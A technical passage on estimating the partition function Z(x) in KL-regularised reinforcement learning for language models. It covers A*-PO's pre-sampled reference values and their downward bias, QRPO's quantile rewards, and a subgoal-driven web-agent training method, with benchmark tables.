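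Xu and colleagues also describe two alternatives. One trains a separate value network to predict log Z(x), as path consistency learning did in 2017. The other averages r − β log(π/π_ref) over the sampled responses. If the responses come from the current policy, this average estimates the KL-penalised objective, which equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). In the running example, it would start at 0.7, the mean reward, and rise to 1.027 as the policy approached π*.

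### Sampling the reference model in advance

If the reference policy never changes, neither does Z(x), so a developer can estimate it before training starts. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, did this in a method called A*-PO. For each problem they drew N = 8 answers from the reference model and computed

V̂(x) = β log( (1/N) Σ exp( r(x,y_i)/β ) ).

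This gives an estimate V̂ of the soft value V*(x) = β log Z(x). Training then needs only one new answer per problem at each step, and it fits β log(π_θ/π_ref) to r − V̂.

The estimate V̂ is too low on average. The logarithm flattens out as its argument grows, so overestimating the average raises V̂ by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers V̂. If the reference model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time, all eight sampled answers are wrong in 43 per cent of cases, and V̂ is then zero. The error is modest at β = 0.5, where the true value is 0.247 and the estimates average 0.207. At β = 0.001, the true value is 0.998 and the estimates average only about 0.57.

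V̂ approaches the highest reward in the sample as β falls to zero, and the mean reward as β grows. The highest reward is 1 if any of the eight answers is correct. Brantley and colleagues used β = 0.5 for the estimate to keep it smooth, but β = 0.001 for training to let the policy move further from the reference policy.

With two values of β, the targets are no longer consistent. For the problem above, a correct answer has a target log-ratio of (1 − 0.247)/0.001 = 753, although no policy can make correct answers more than ten times as common as they already are. Training can still work because the answers come from the current policy. For such answers, each step follows the average of

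( r − β log(π/π_ref) − V̂ ) ∇log π.

The average of ∇log π under the policy is zero, so V̂ has no effect on the expected step as long as the responses come from the current policy. In that case, a poor estimate only adds noise. Errors in Z(x) are therefore most harmful when training uses stored responses or responses from an older policy.

Brantley and colleagues proved that, with a single β, their method approaches π* if the reference model solves every problem with probability at least v > 0. The part of the shortfall due to V̂ shrinks like N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many samples. The bound grows as v falls, unless β is large.

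They trained Qwen2.5 models on problems from high-school competitions. These are the results with 7 billion parameters:

| Method | MATH 500 (%) | Training time (hours) | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.8 | – | – |
| PPO | 74.4 | 20.5 | 0.133 |
| GRPO | 73.2 | 20.2 | 0.172 |
| REBEL | 74.6 | 14.7 | 0.124 |
| A*-PO | 76.2 | 11.0 | 0.078 |

The time for A*-PO includes the initial sampling. Its lead in accuracy is within the margin of error for a 500-question test, and with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters it was about as accurate as the other methods. Its speed advantage is clearer, although GRPO compared only two answers per problem, whereas Xu and colleagues gave it 16. On longer reasoning problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, A*-PO took 49 hours, PPO 88 and GRPO 90, with similar average accuracy. REBEL ran out of memory because it processes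 two responses at once.

In further tests with the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose with the number of initial samples and levelled off at about eight. Dropping every problem for which all eight sampled answers were wrong also cut training time by 28 per cent without reducing accuracy.

### Quantile rewards

Z(x) is harder to estimate with reward-model scores than with pass-or-fail results, because a few very high scores can dominate it. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, consider normally distributed rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At β = 0.1, β log Z is 5, and most of Z comes from responses with rewards about ten standard deviations above the mean. An estimate of β log Z from ten samples can't exceed the highest reward among them, which is typically about 1.5. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a reliable estimate would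 take roughly 10^40 samples or more.

Scores from real reward models are unlikely to have such a long tail. If they stopped at three standard deviations, a few thousand samples would be enough, but that is still a lot to draw for every prompt.

Their method, QRPO, changes the reward so that Z(x) has a known value. It replaces each reward with its quantile q, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. A response better than 90 per cent of them has a quantile reward of 0.9. If rewards vary continuously, the quantiles of the reference model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution looked like. Hence

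Z = ∫₀¹ exp(q/β) dq = β( exp(1/β) − 1 ),

which is the same for every prompt. At β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77, so only responses in the top 23 per cent should become more likely.

The formula is exact only for continuous rewards. In the running example, where the quantiles are 0.5, 0.8 and 1, the true Z at β = 1 is 2.036, but the formula gives 1.718. When rewards take only a few values, Matrenok and colleagues estimate how often each occurs and compute Z from those frequencies.

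Using quantiles also changes which policy is best. Rewards of (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 4) have the same quantiles, so the size of the gaps no longer matters. For continuous rewards, a response's quantile is the probability that it beats a random response from the reference model. It is therefore the win rate that IPO maximises when the reward model alone decides each comparison and the reference model generates the competing responses. For small β, the best policy is close to sampling 1/β + 1 responses from the reference model and keeping the one with the highest reward. At β = 0.1, this is the best of 11, and no response becomes more than about ten times as likely as under the reference model.

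A developer still has to estimate the quantiles by sampling, but this is much easier than estimating log Z. The estimated quantile is right on average, so with a squared loss the noise averages out over many examples. Even one reference response can be enough, in which case the estimate is 1 if the training response scores at least as high as the reference response and 0 otherwise.

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods and used validation data to pick the best from each method. The first four result columns give length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, each trained on two data sets. The last column gives the share of tests the Llama model passed on LeetCode programming problems.

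| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

QRPO came first or tied for first in every column, often narrowly. The main chat results used only one or three reference responses per prompt. When the training responses came from the reference model, using more reference responses steadily improved the result. When they came from a stronger model, using more made little difference, since most of the stronger model's responses outscored nearly everything the reference model wrote.

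The best chat results used β = 0.0003. At that setting β log Z is 0.998, almost the highest possible reward, so nearly every response in the data should become less likely. How the network generalises then determines which other responses become more likely. Matrenok and colleagues saw such runs improve quickly and later deteriorate sharply, and they advise against such a small β when a model must do many different tasks. The chat results are therefore weak evidence that an exact Z matters. The experiments also did not include PPO or GRPO.

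### Training web agents

When an agent takes many steps, the soft value V*(s) of each state plays the role that β log Z(x) plays for a single response. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to use websites by fitting β log(π_θ/π_ref) for each action to an estimated advantage. A second network, the critic, predicts the chance that the agent will complete the task from the current state. Because the critic learns from a plain average of successes and failures, the method resembles the mean-reward shortcut, applied to every state instead of every prompt.

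The method does not need pairs of runs, and the log-ratios do not have to add up correctly along a run. Unpredictable web pages, which can mislead DPO, add only noise to the targets if the critic is accurate. But the targets also include a bonus for progress towards subgoals proposed by a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The bonus is a difference in potential without the discount factor, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping does not apply. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and call the target a "surrogate".

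Their training raised the success rate of Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, from 6.4 to 43.0 per cent on the WebArena-Lite benchmark. The best earlier open model, WebRL, had reached 38.8 per cent. The gain came from the whole system, including the subgoals and a curriculum built around the agent's failures, so it is unclear how much the regression contributed.
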